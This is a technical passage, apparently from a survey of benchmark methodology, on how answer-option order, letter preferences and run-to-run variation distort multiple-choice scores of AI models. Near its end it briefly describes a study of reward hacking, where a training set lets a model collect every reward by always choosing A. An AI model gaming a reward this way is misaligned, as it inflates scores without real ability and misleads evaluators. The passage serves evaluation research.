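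In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, the SenseTime group (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later trained open models on about eight million spatial examples. They compared these models with others using ordinary accuracy, but also used circular tests to check whether their own models had learned spatial skills or only shortcuts. Using different tests for the two purposes seems right. On MMSI, their best model scored 43.3%, against 41.8% for GPT-5 and 45.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, though a 1.5-point lead over GPT-5 on 1,000 questions is too small to show which of the two is better.

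### Chance-adjusted accuracy

An evaluator can also correct for guessing without rotating anything, as with PoVisLE's yes/no scores. Wang and colleagues use the same correction on SITE, with the chance level averaged over questions that have different numbers of options. If question i has n_i options and X_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

```
chance-adjusted accuracy = (Σ_i X_i − Σ_i 1/n_i) / (N − Σ_i 1/n_i)
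                         = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r)
```

Here r is the accuracy expected from random guessing, the average of 1/n_i. Random guessing scores 0% on average, and a perfect model scores 100%. Cai and colleagues used this score to compare benchmarks. They point out that it enlarges the differences between models by a third on four-option questions and doubles them on two-option questions.

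The correction assumes that the answer key is balanced or that guesses are evenly spread. A model that always answers A shows what happens when neither is true:

| Right answers at A, % | One order, % | Chance-adjusted, % | Average over rotations, % | Average, chance-adjusted, % | All rotations, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 15 | −13.3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
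| 40 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In all three rows, the model cannot work out any of the answers. When each question is asked in only one order, its corrected score ranges from −13.3% to 20%, depending on the answer key. The correction subtracts the score an average guesser would get, but this model can score above or below that by luck.

The same thing happens when a model can answer some of the questions. Suppose it can answer 40% of them and picks A for the rest, and A is correct for 40% of the rest. Its one-order score is 64%, which the chance correction lowers only to 52%. Its average over rotations is 55%, which the same correction lowers to 40%, the share it can answer. The average still needs the correction because rotation removes the gain from A being correct more often than chance, but not the credit for guessing.

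Scores can also fall below zero for reasons unrelated to guessing. Grok 4 scored −6.6% on SpatialViz, another of the eight benchmarks, partly because its reasoning sometimes ran past the length limit and Cai and colleagues counted the truncated replies as wrong.

On MMSI, the chance-adjusted score from one order is lower than the score under all rotations for all three models: 22.5% versus 26.1% for GPT-5, 10.8% versus 13.8% for GPT-5-mini, and 8.4% versus 9.8% for GPT-5-nano. If the models either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the letters, the two scores would agree to within half a point, apart from noise.

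One possible reason is that MMSI's wrong options are tempting. A model guessing on such a question is right less than a quarter of the time, so subtracting a quarter for luck takes away too much. Another is that the models sometimes guess by content and pick the same option wherever it moves, which would make the strict score too high. Doing this on a fifth of the questions it didn't know would be enough to produce GPT-5's gap. The published scores fit either explanation.

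Ma and colleagues found a strong version of the first effect in small models. They picked out 55 combinations of model, image set and options in which the model always chose correctly between two directions, such as left and right, in both orders. Adding a third direction, such as "behind", cut the share of images the model got right in every order by at least 80 percentage points. In almost 98% of the errors, the model chose the added direction. The average fall was 97.8 points with an added direction and 16.7 points with an irrelevant word such as "violin". They selected these cases for being extreme, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

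Averaging over rotations can't correct this kind of preference, because it follows the word to whichever letter holds it. The model does fail under the strict rule, but a zero may not mean that it cannot see where the objects are. One LLaVA model was tested on 2,000 images of a sphere and a dog, and there was no image for which it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four directions. Ma and colleagues then trained only its language component, using pictures of a different pair of objects, and left the part that processes images unchanged. The retrained model answered correctly in every order for all 2,000 images.

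## Forty-one open models: how often answers change and which letters they favour

A model can get a strict score as low as GPT-5-nano's 9.8% on MMSI because it often changes its answer when the options move, or because it keeps choosing the same letter. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues showed how to measure these two causes separately, and did so for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, asking every question in every rotation.

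The models come from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. All are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Two of the benchmarks have two options per question, nine have four and one has ten. In the main experiment, Ok and colleagues took the letter that the model gave the highest probability of coming next as its answer. Repeating a question with the options in the same order would give the same answer, so every change comes from the order. The drawback is that the models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

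### Stable and flipping questions

One test question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations. This was correct in the original order, where A was heat, but in the other rotations it meant choosing electrical, solar and then light. The question counts as flipping because the content of the model's answer changed.

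In the three orders the model got wrong, it still gave the right answer, heat, probabilities of 44%, 44% and 32%, and gave the rest to whichever option was at A.

For each question, a model may choose the right content in every rotation, choose the same wrong content in every rotation (stable-wrong), or change its choice between rotations (a flip). The all-rotations score is the share of questions it gets right in every rotation, and the flip rate is the share on which it flips. Computing the flip rate doesn't require an answer key, because it depends only on whether the chosen content changed.

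### Why the letter shares equal flip rate times skew

If a model's choices depended only on content, each of the K letters would make up 1/K of its answers over all the rotations. The standard deviation of the letters' actual shares is a common measure of letter preference.

A question with a stable answer can't make the shares uneven. Its chosen content visits each letter once, so the question adds exactly one answer to each letter, whether the content is right or wrong. All the unevenness has to come from flipping questions. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. Then

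```
share of all answers at r   = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)
share at r − 1/K            = F × (g(r) − 1/K)
SD of the letter shares     = F × SD of g
                            = flip rate × positional skew
```

The positional skew is the standard deviation of g. For example, suppose 30% of the questions flip, and the answers to those questions are 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D.

| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation, points |
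| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable questions (70%) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Flipping questions (30%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 11.2 |
| All questions | 29.5 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 3.4 |

The last figure, 3.4, is the 30% flip rate multiplied by the skew of 11.2. A model that flipped on 60% of questions with half the skew would also get 3.4, so the combined figure doesn't distinguish between them. Ok and colleagues found a real example. The spread of letter shares is nearly the same for Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a logic test, but one has a high flip rate and low skew, and the other has the reverse.

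The combined figure can also mislead. When Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, the flip rate and the spread of letter shares moved in opposite directions in 30% of the comparisons. The instruction-trained versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips were sometimes much more concentrated on a few letters.

*CMMU*'s BiasRate has the same ambiguity. It is a variance computed only over failed questions, including those where the model picks the same wrong answer in every rotation and its letters therefore spread evenly. The square root of BiasRate is therefore the skew among questions that flip, multiplied by the share of failed questions that flip.

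The identity follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any set of orders that places each option's text at each letter equally often. With four randomly drawn orders, the spread of letter shares typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

### What makes up the all-rotations score

The same three groups connect the two rotation scores. Questions that are always right contribute fully to the average, stable-wrong questions contribute nothing, and flipping questions contribute in proportion to how often they are right:

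```
rotation-averaged accuracy = all-rotations score
                             + flip rate × accuracy on flipping questions
```

Suppose a model is always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and changes its answer under rotation on the other 30%, where it is right half the time. Its average score is 60 + 30 × 0.5 = 75%, and its all-rotations score is 60%. The all-rotations score is the same whether its answers to that 30% are spread evenly across the letters or concentrated on A and B.

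The equation also gives a minimum flip rate for models with only published average and strict scores. A model gets at least one rotation of a flipping question wrong, so its accuracy on flipping questions can't exceed (K − 1)/K, or 75% with four options. GPT-5's average on MMSI was 15.2 points above its strict score, so it flipped on at least 20% of the questions. The minimum for GPT-5-nano is 26%.

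With K options and an average accuracy of A, the strict score is at least 1 − K(1 − A). It equals this bound only when no question is stable-wrong and the model misses every flipping question exactly once. In the example, the bound is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, far below the actual score of 60%. The bound is above zero only when average accuracy exceeds 75% with four options, or 90% with ten.

If every right answer is at the same letter, moving them all to another letter can change accuracy by at most the flip rate, because stable questions give the same result wherever the right answer is.

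### Near-ties and letter preferences

More accurate models change their answers less often. Across all model-benchmark pairs, accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.95 with flip rate but only −0.33 with the skew.

Part of the stronger correlation is unavoidable, because an answer can flip only if the model is wrong in at least one rotation, and an accurate model gives few wrong answers. On four-option tests, this limits the flip rate only when average accuracy is above 75%. At or below 75%, the correlation is still −0.88. Above 75%, it is about what the limit alone would produce, so a low flip rate in a very accurate model adds little information beyond its accuracy.

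Answers flip mostly on questions where the model's two leading options are close in probability. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between those two options in the original order and found that, given one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the gap still distinguished the flipping ones 76% of the time, so the pattern isn't just a result of models being surer of answers they get right. These results give good support to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion that uncertainty among the top choices causes order sensitivity, though a correlation can't prove it.

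The skew closely follows each model's letter prior, its general preference for each letter regardless of the option's content. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior from 5% of the questions and compared it with the letters that flipping answers moved to on the other 95%. On four-option tests, the median cosine similarity was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. It was −0.10 when they assigned the same prior to the wrong letters. Dividing the prior out of the models' probabilities cut the skew by about 36% on average but the flip rate by only 2%.

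Khan and colleagues deliberately damaged models by storing their weights at four bits each. This cut the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 49% to 35%. Its answers changed more often between option orders, but no more than they would if random guesses had replaced some of the original answers. Its letter preference grew far more than such guessing would explain. It chose A 78% of the time, and the share of answers that would have to move to even out the letters rose from 15% to 53%. In the larger Qwen3-1.7B, which lost less accuracy, that share rose only from 7% to 12%.

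Ok and colleagues also ran three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1-sol flipped on 3.6% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 11.6% and GPT-6-luna on 34.2%. None of the three showed a significant letter preference under a conservative test. The closed models can answer differently when asked the same question twice, so their flip rates aren't comparable with those of the open models. For GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, repeating the questions in their original order changed about as many answers as rotating the options.

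### Four rotations and all 24 orders

Any question that flips under the four rotations also flips under all 24 orders, so rotation can underestimate the full flip rate but not overestimate it. Ok and colleagues tested eight of the models on four benchmarks using all 24 orders. The flip rate averaged 0.377 under rotation and 0.472 under all orders. The two measures ranked the model-benchmark pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

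Rotation is therefore good enough for comparing models, and it takes a sixth of the compute. It is less reliable for judging a single question, since it caught only 77% of the questions on which correctness depends on the order of the options.

Four rotations also keep most neighbouring options together, which might hide some effects. Ok and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing the rotations with the 11 other sets of four orders that place each option once at each letter and never include both an order and its reverse. Some of these sets separate neighbouring options. Their average flip rates ranged from 37.5% to 38.7%, against 37.7% for the usual rotations, so keeping neighbours together seems to make little difference overall. However, about one in ten of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped under any given other set.

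### Letter or position

A skew toward A could mean that a model favours either the letter itself or the top of the list, and rotation can't show which.

Zheng and colleagues scrambled the labels in some runs and removed them in others, and attributed the bias mainly to the symbols. When B can label any place in the list, a preference for the second place no longer favours B, so any remaining preference for B is for the symbol. Removing the labels cut the spread in accuracy between letters by an average of 6.4 points across their 20 models on MMLU. In llama-2-13B, however, the spread rose from 7.5 points to 9.6 without labels, perhaps because the preferences for symbol and position had partly offset each other.

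A weakness of the removal test is that taking away the letters also changes how the model answers. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo write out the whole option, and for the open models they compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Some of the improvement may come from this new way of answering.

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the option letters and asked each question twice, making one of three changes between runs. The table shows how often the models' answers changed on MMLU, in percent.

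| Change between the two runs | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels reversed, contents stay in place | 15.9 | 19.0 | 24.2 |
| List reversed, each content keeps its label | 25.6 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Contents reversed, labels stay in place | 32.1 | 36.3 | 28.8 |

For these three models, reversing the order of the options changed more answers than reversing the labels in 17 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks. Position therefore seems to be the larger cause of changed answers. Three sizes of Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern.

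The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted changed answers, which is a kind of flip rate. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across the letters, which also depends on whether the changes consistently favour the same letters. An option's position could change many answers in no consistent direction, while the symbols account for most of the preference for particular letters.

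More recent evidence does not settle it either. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, replaced the Latin labels with Cyrillic letters or digits and found that a tendency to avoid the first option hardly changed. This suggests that the tendency comes from position, unless models treat any first label alike, whether it is A or 1. Tang and colleagues found that when models write questions, leaving out the letters makes them put the right answer first even more often. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result shows that models can prefer a position even without letters.

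### The ABCD protocol

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, proposed removing the letters. They put a dash in front of every option and tell the model to end its reply by repeating its chosen option word for word. A program extracts that final answer, and a small language model turns it and each option into vectors. The option whose vector is most similar to the answer's counts as the model's choice. In their timing test, this took about 3% longer than asking for a letter.

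They tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, with the answers in their original order and with the right answer moved to each position in turn. Across these runs, the variance in a model's accuracy was on average a third as large under the new protocol as under the ordinary one.

| Benchmark | Variance with dashes, divided by variance with letters |
| --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 |
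| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |

The average probably overstates how well the protocol would work in ordinary use. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and on every benchmark except GPQA, Nowak and colleagues moved the right answers in the examples to the same position as the right answer in the test question. A model could then score well by copying the letter that was right in the examples. Some did this on NonsenseQA, a set of questions made of random words, where chance is 25% and several models scored above 95%. Few real evaluations would contain such a cue. GPQA is the fairer test because its examples stayed as they were. On GPQA, variance fell by half and 9 of the 13 models improved.

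On NonsenseQA, making models write out the full answer reduced the inflated scores more than replacing the letters with dashes did, and doing both reduced them most. This adds to the doubt about the earlier removal test, because much of the effect that disappeared with the letters may have come from how the models answered.

The protocol can't remove a preference for position, because a list of dashes still has a first item and a last one, but it could help to measure that preference. If a model writes out its answers to questions in every rotation, once with letters and once with dashes, any skew in the dashed version has to come from position, and the difference between the two versions shows the effect of the letters.

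### Two remedies

The usual remedies work on a model's answers and, unlike training for consistency, don't change the model. The simplest is a majority vote over several option orders. *PageRecall* used three orders and raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, although this came from only two changed answers. A vote over a fixed set of orders always gives one final answer, so the flip rate is zero by definition, even if that answer is wrong.

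PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, estimates the letter prior and divides it out. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is a product of two parts, one for the letter and one for the content beside it:

```
log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + log belief(content at i) + constant
```

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the log probabilities over the rotations. Every content has been at every letter once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for each letter, and only differences in the prior remain.
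3. Average the resulting priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the largest result.

Suppose the prior is 40% for A, 25% for B, 20% for C and 15% for D. On a new question, the model gives A 40%, B 15%, C 30% and D 15%. Dividing these by the prior gives 1.0, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.0, so the answer changes from A to C. PriDe needs no answer key, and with four options it takes 1.15 times as many prompts as asking each question once. Because A is always first, the prior combines any preference for the letter with any preference for the position, and PriDe corrects for both without separating them.

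PriDe raised MMLU accuracy by an average of 1.2 points across the 20 models. Averaging the probabilities over all four rotations raised it by 4.9 points, but required asking each question four times instead of once.

The reversal product comes from Wei and colleagues. It needs two prompts for every question and no estimate of the prior. The evaluator asks the question in one order and again in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each content, and chooses the content with the largest product. For the question about the planet with the shortest year, the probabilities might be these:

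| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury listed first | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Mercury listed last | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.158 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The model picks Venus in the first order and Mercury when the order is reversed. Mercury has the highest product, so it is the final answer. This method raised GPT-3.5's scores on the six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.6 points when the options' contents moved and the labels stayed in place.

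Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels, because an answer gains as much at A as it loses at D. A preference for both ends over the middle doesn't cancel, and a preference for A alone cancels only partly. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shapes to the models' scores. In the models' own preferences on four-option tests, about half of the spread remained after reversal.

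They then compared the two remedies on the benchmarks with four or ten options. The accuracy range in the table is accuracy with every right answer at the best letter minus accuracy with every right answer at the worst letter. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order on a benchmark changes from one rotation to another. The change in the all-rotations score is calculated from the two rows above it, because the three groups of questions always add up to 100%.

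| | No remedy | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy range across letters, points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank reversals, % of pairs | 15.4 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Change in average accuracy, points | 0 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in flip rate, points | 0 | −0.8 | −15.0 | −15.7 |
| Change in stable-wrong share, points | 0 | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |
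| Change in all-rotations score, points | 0 | +0.5 | +8.8 | +9.1 |

PriDe and the reversal product do about equally well on the accuracy range, but PriDe leaves the rankings as unstable as before. This is probably because the right answers in any one rotation of a benchmark are spread over all the letters, so a general preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others. The rankings change with the number of individual answers that flip, and PriDe hardly reduces that number, since 3.5% of questions stop flipping but 2.7% start.

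The reversal product stops far more flips, but about two in five of the questions that stop flipping end up with a wrong answer. In nine out of ten such cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option most often across the different orders. The product makes the model consistently give the answer it already favoured, which is useful if that answer is right. A lower flip rate is therefore not in itself an improvement, and Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy beside it.

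### Uncertainty and preference in a low strict score

A model loses credit under the strict rule on both stable-wrong and flipping questions. Letters and positions don't cause the stable-wrong losses, because the model picks the same wrong content wherever it appears.

Dividing out each model's general letter preference with PriDe raised the all-rotations score by only about half a point on average. This is rough evidence that the preference doesn't cause most flips, since removing it would otherwise have let many of the flipping questions pass. On most of those questions, the model gives similar probabilities to two or more options, and its answer still changes after the correction.

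But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. In these experiments, a model that ignored order would give the same answer every time, however close its top two options were, so the order itself must affect the choice. Since removing one shared preference changes so little, the rest of the effect must vary from question to question or come from errors in the estimated prior. Ok and colleagues did not separate the two.

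An average over many models can also hide a few in which letter preference matters a great deal. One is the damaged Qwen3-0.6B, which answered A 78% of the time. When Khan and colleagues averaged its probabilities over four rotations, so that the preference for A helped each answer option once, its accuracy rose from 35% to 48%. The undamaged model gained only 5 points from the same averaging. An evaluator who has the letter probabilities for every rotation can check any open model for this without running it again, by dividing out the letter prior and recomputing the strict score.

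## FrameEvidence: telling option-order effects from run-to-run variation

Ok and colleagues could attribute every flip in their open models' answers to option order, because those models always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Most commercial models usually generate text with some randomness, so their answers may vary across four runs of a question even if the options stay in the same order. The all-rotations score also counts those changes against the model.

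### What independent slips would cost

If a model answers each of K independent tries correctly with probability q, it gets all K right with probability q^K. For four rotations, the table compares this probability with the lowest and highest all-rotations scores possible at the same average accuracy.

| Average accuracy, % | Lowest possible, % | Independent slips (q^4), % | Highest possible, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
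| 95 | 80 | 81 | 95 |
| 90 | 60 | 66 | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 41 | 80 |
| 45 | 0 | 4 | 45 |

For an accurate model, the share of questions it gets right on all four tries is close to its lowest when errors are independent. Real scores are usually higher because questions differ in difficulty, and a model that misses a question once is more likely to miss it again. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, and it gets all four tries right on 70% of the questions, compared with 66% if it had a 90% chance on every try.

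Option order can instead lower the score toward its minimum if a model misses many questions in only one rotation each. The two effects can offset each other, so q^4 is a useful reference point but a poor prediction. A score above q^4 doesn't show that option order is harmless.

### Five sets of rotation results

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *FrameEvidence*, went further and repeated the questions without moving the options. Their benchmark has 960 four-option questions in Chinese about the positions of objects shown in one to five images. Half ask about the same two objects from different viewpoints. For example, an object to the left of a lamp from the camera's viewpoint may be in front of it from the viewpoint of a person in the scene. The other half add or remove images, and after a removal the right answer may be that there is not enough information.

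FrameEvidence tests GPT-5.6 and two small open models on 288 held-out questions, each asked in all four rotations. It also tests versions of the open models trained for the study on other questions from the benchmark, and the table averages three training runs for each. The GPT-5.6 runs went through a gateway under the name gpt-5.6-sol, with low reasoning effort requested and the temperature, which controls randomness, left unset. The open models ran at temperature zero.

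| Model | Original order, % | Average over rotations, % | All rotations, % | Same option every time, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 35.2 | 36.0 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.2 | 28.0 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained | 32.8 | 30.9 | 6.0 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.9 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 |

The last row probably reflects technical failures. In the retained copy of that run, 446 of 1,152 calls failed, and counting those failures as wrong answers gives the same scores as the row. The model was right on 31% of the calls that returned an answer, close to its 29% in an ordinary run. Its large gain in strict-rule score after training is therefore not good evidence that training made it less sensitive to order.

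If GPT-5.6's errors were independent across rotations, its average of 42.8% would give an all-rotations score of 3.4%. Its actual score is more than five times that, so its errors are concentrated on the same questions.

GPT-5.6 and the untrained InternVL have similar flip rates, 73% and 76%, but apparently for different reasons. When Luo and colleagues reran InternVL with the options in the original order, it changed 11 of its 288 answers, or 3.8%. At that rate, four runs in the same order would disagree on at most about 11% of the questions, so most of InternVL's flips must come from moving the options. GPT-5.6 changed 134 answers, or 46.5%, when the order stayed the same.

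### 117, 131 and 130 right in the same order

GPT-5.6 answered the 288 questions in their original order three times, with the same prompts, images and recorded settings. It got 117 right in the main comparison of models, 131 in the rotation experiment and 130 in a further repeat.

Between the first two runs, 38 questions went from right to wrong and 52 from wrong to right, while another 46 moved from one wrong option to another. As in the LSAT study, the changes mostly cancel out in the total. If 90 questions change between right and wrong at random, a gap of at least 14 between gains and losses occurs about one time in six. If the options had been reordered between these two runs, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for an effect of order.

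Luo and colleagues estimate the difference at 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 16.7. They calculated the interval by resampling groups of related questions, so it reflects how much the difference depends on the choice of questions, but not the effect of any changes to the service between the two dates.

Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons that don't involve option order. When the number of solved examples in the prompt went from two to three, GPT-5.6's score rose from 48.3% to 50.0%, with 48 questions newly right and 43 newly wrong. Repeating the main run unchanged produced 53 newly right and 40 newly wrong.

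### Rotations against repeats, two runs at a time

Answers have more chances to differ across four rotations than across two repeats, so comparing the two flip rates directly would exaggerate the effect of order. Luo and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.6's original-order run from the rotation experiment with one run at a time, first the same-order repeat and then each of the other three rotations. Ok and colleagues also compared runs in pairs for their closed models.

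| Second run | Same option as the first run, % | Right in both runs, % | Right in both: repeat minus rotation, points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original order again | 53.5 | 28.5 | |
| Rotation 1 | 59.4 | 31.3 | −2.8 (−7.3 to 1.4) |
| Rotation 2 | 54.9 | 30.6 | −2.1 (−6.6 to 2.4) |
| Rotation 3 | 51.4 | 28.1 | 0.3 (−4.2 to 4.9) |

The repeat beats only rotation 3, and by one question. If moving the options made the model less reliable, the repeat would beat the other rotations too. All three intervals include zero, but they don't rule out an order effect of a few points.

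Luo and colleagues also calculated intervals after grouping the questions into 13 larger clusters by shared images or scenes. With these clusters, the interval for one difference excludes zero: GPT-5.6 chose the same option more often after rotation 1 than after the repeat. There is no obvious reason why moving the options would make a model more consistent, so chance or a change in the service seems more likely.

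Luo and colleagues conclude that rotation scores also reflect variation between runs. GPT-5.6's score fell from 45.5% to 18.8% under rotation, but their data don't show how much of that fall four runs in a single order would have produced, because they include only two such runs. The model was right in both runs on 28.5% of questions. If runs are independent on any given question, it would be right in all four on between 8% and 28.5% of questions. If difficulty also varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a common assumption, the figure is about 16%. This is slightly below the score under rotation, so run-to-run variation alone could explain the whole fall.

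### Facet-Probe and the two Gemini models

Option order seems to matter more for Gemini on easier questions. Facet-Probe, an audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, covers the order of options, text passages, ranked documents, images, and mixtures of text and images. When only the option order changed, the 18 models changed their answers on an average of 36% of questions.

To estimate how many flips came from decoding, the step in which a model turns probabilities into words, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a control on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. They asked each question six times in one order and compared the result with six different orders:

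```
order excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six repeats
```

The comparison uses six calls with the options reordered and six with the order fixed, so answers have the same number of chances to change in each condition. At a temperature of zero, the extra changes under reordering made up about 51% to 75% of the flip rate on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemini-Pro changed its answer on roughly one MMLU-Pro question in ten, so order accounts for about 5 to 8 questions in every hundred. The rest changed even with the order fixed and the temperature at zero, perhaps because of variation in the provider's systems.

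At higher temperatures, the average excess for option order shrank from 5.2 points to 1.7 for Gemini-Pro and from 4.9 to 2.2 for Gemini-Flash. This is partly because the measure counts each question as a flip at most once. A model that picks at random between two equally likely options will change its answer at least once in six tries 97% of the time, so reordering the options can add almost no flips. Paruchuri and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy varies between orders after allowing for decoding noise. That figure fell by a much smaller proportion, from 13.4 points to 10.2 for Gemini-Pro and from 17.3 to 14.1 for Gemini-Flash.

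The other 16 models have no matching control at temperature zero, so their flip rates still combine option-order effects with run-to-run variation. As a rougher check, Paruchuri and colleagues asked all six commercial models each question three times in every order and kept the majority answer. The flip rates changed by no more than 4 points, so occasional slips can't explain most of the flips. But a majority of three does little to stabilize a model's answer when two options are nearly tied.

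Comparing probabilities avoids some of these problems. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares Jev with Laya, another small system, using the probability each returns for every option. Repeating a request shifted an average of 1.6% to 4.2% of the probability between options, depending on the dataset. Reordering the options shifted 6% to 17% in Jev and 45% to 55% in Laya. Each dataset had only 30 examples, but the gap between repeating and reordering is wide, and it agrees with the large order effect that Song and colleagues found in Jev.

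### Humanity's First Exam

A model's score can fall sharply when every answer must be correct, even if there are no answer options to reorder. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of one original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to answer every prompt in a family correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

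In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) lists changes to the wording, objects or layout in the variants, but not reordered options. The two examples that Kelly and colleagues print ask for a number of coffee mugs and a list of colours, so they have no options to reorder. The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is therefore evidence about reliability in general, not evidence of an option-order effect.

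FrameEvidence also illustrates correlated failures. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right for 70% of the families, but it did so for 92.4%. Most of its errors must therefore have fallen in a few families. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which fits that pattern.

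A model can lose credit on the family score either by answering one prompt inconsistently or by handling one variant worse than the others. Comparing four attempts at one prompt with one attempt at each of the four variants would help separate these two kinds of failure.

### K rotations against K repeats

The same comparison works for option order. The evaluator asks each question in K rotations, asks it K times in one order, and gives credit in both cases only if all K answers are right. Let p_i(s) be the probability that the model answers question i correctly in rotation s. If the runs are independent on each question, the expected scores are

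```
K rotations                 = (1/N) Σ_i [ p_i(0) × p_i(1) × ... × p_i(K−1) ]
K repeats of original order = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(0)^K
order effect                = repeats − rotations
```

Each score is a product of K probabilities, so random errors lower both, and hard questions stay hard in both. The table gives expected scores for four kinds of model, assuming a balanced answer key and, in the third row, that the weak order is the original one on a quarter of the questions.

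| The model | Average over rotations, % | Four repeats, % | Four rotations, % | Order effect, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is right 90% of the time on every question, in any order | 90 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| is always right in three orders and right 60% of the time in the fourth | 90 | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| always answers A | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

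The first three models have the same average accuracy, but the all-rotations score alone would be misleading about two of them. On that score, the first model is 24 points below the second, although option order affects neither, and only 6 points above the third, which option order affects a great deal.

Repeating only the original order is risky if that order is unusual. If the third model's weak order were always the original one, the model would score 13% on the repeats and 60% on the rotations, and the measured order effect would be −47 points. Running every rotation K times and averaging would fix this, but with four options it takes 16 passes through the benchmark.

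A design with fewer passes runs each of the four rotations twice, for eight in total. The evaluator compares how often the model is right in both runs of the same order with how often it is right in two runs of different orders. In expectation, the first rate is at least as high as the second, and the two are equal only if each question's chance of a right answer is the same in every order. Mixing requests from different orders, instead of finishing one order before starting the next, also keeps changes to a commercial service from looking like an effect of order. Luo and colleagues ran their repeats and rotations at different times, so they could not rule out an effect from such changes.

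Repeats are unnecessary for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its score on K repeats equals its single-order accuracy, so the drop in accuracy from one order to all rotations is the order effect. That drop still includes questions the model guessed correctly in one order but got wrong in another.

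## WOVEN: checking that a training gain is not a letter habit

Training can raise a model's multiple-choice score just by changing which letter it picks when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly whatever the order of the options. On the other questions, the right answer is at A 15% of the time, at B 20%, at C 25% and at D 40%. The table shows the model's expected scores, in percent.

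| On the 60% it does not know, the model | Original order | Rotation-averaged | All rotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always says A (before training) | 49 | 55 | 40 |
| always says D (after training) | 64 | 55 | 40 |
| guesses evenly (after training) | 55 | 55 | 40.2 |

If training moves the model's letter habit from A to D, its score in the original option order rises by 15 points, but it can still answer only 40% of the questions without relying on that habit.

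A training set can teach a model to favor one letter even when every question is labeled correctly. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a set of 1,266 math questions whose right answer is always at A. A model could earn every reward by always choosing A.

### Four trained models and a letter penalty

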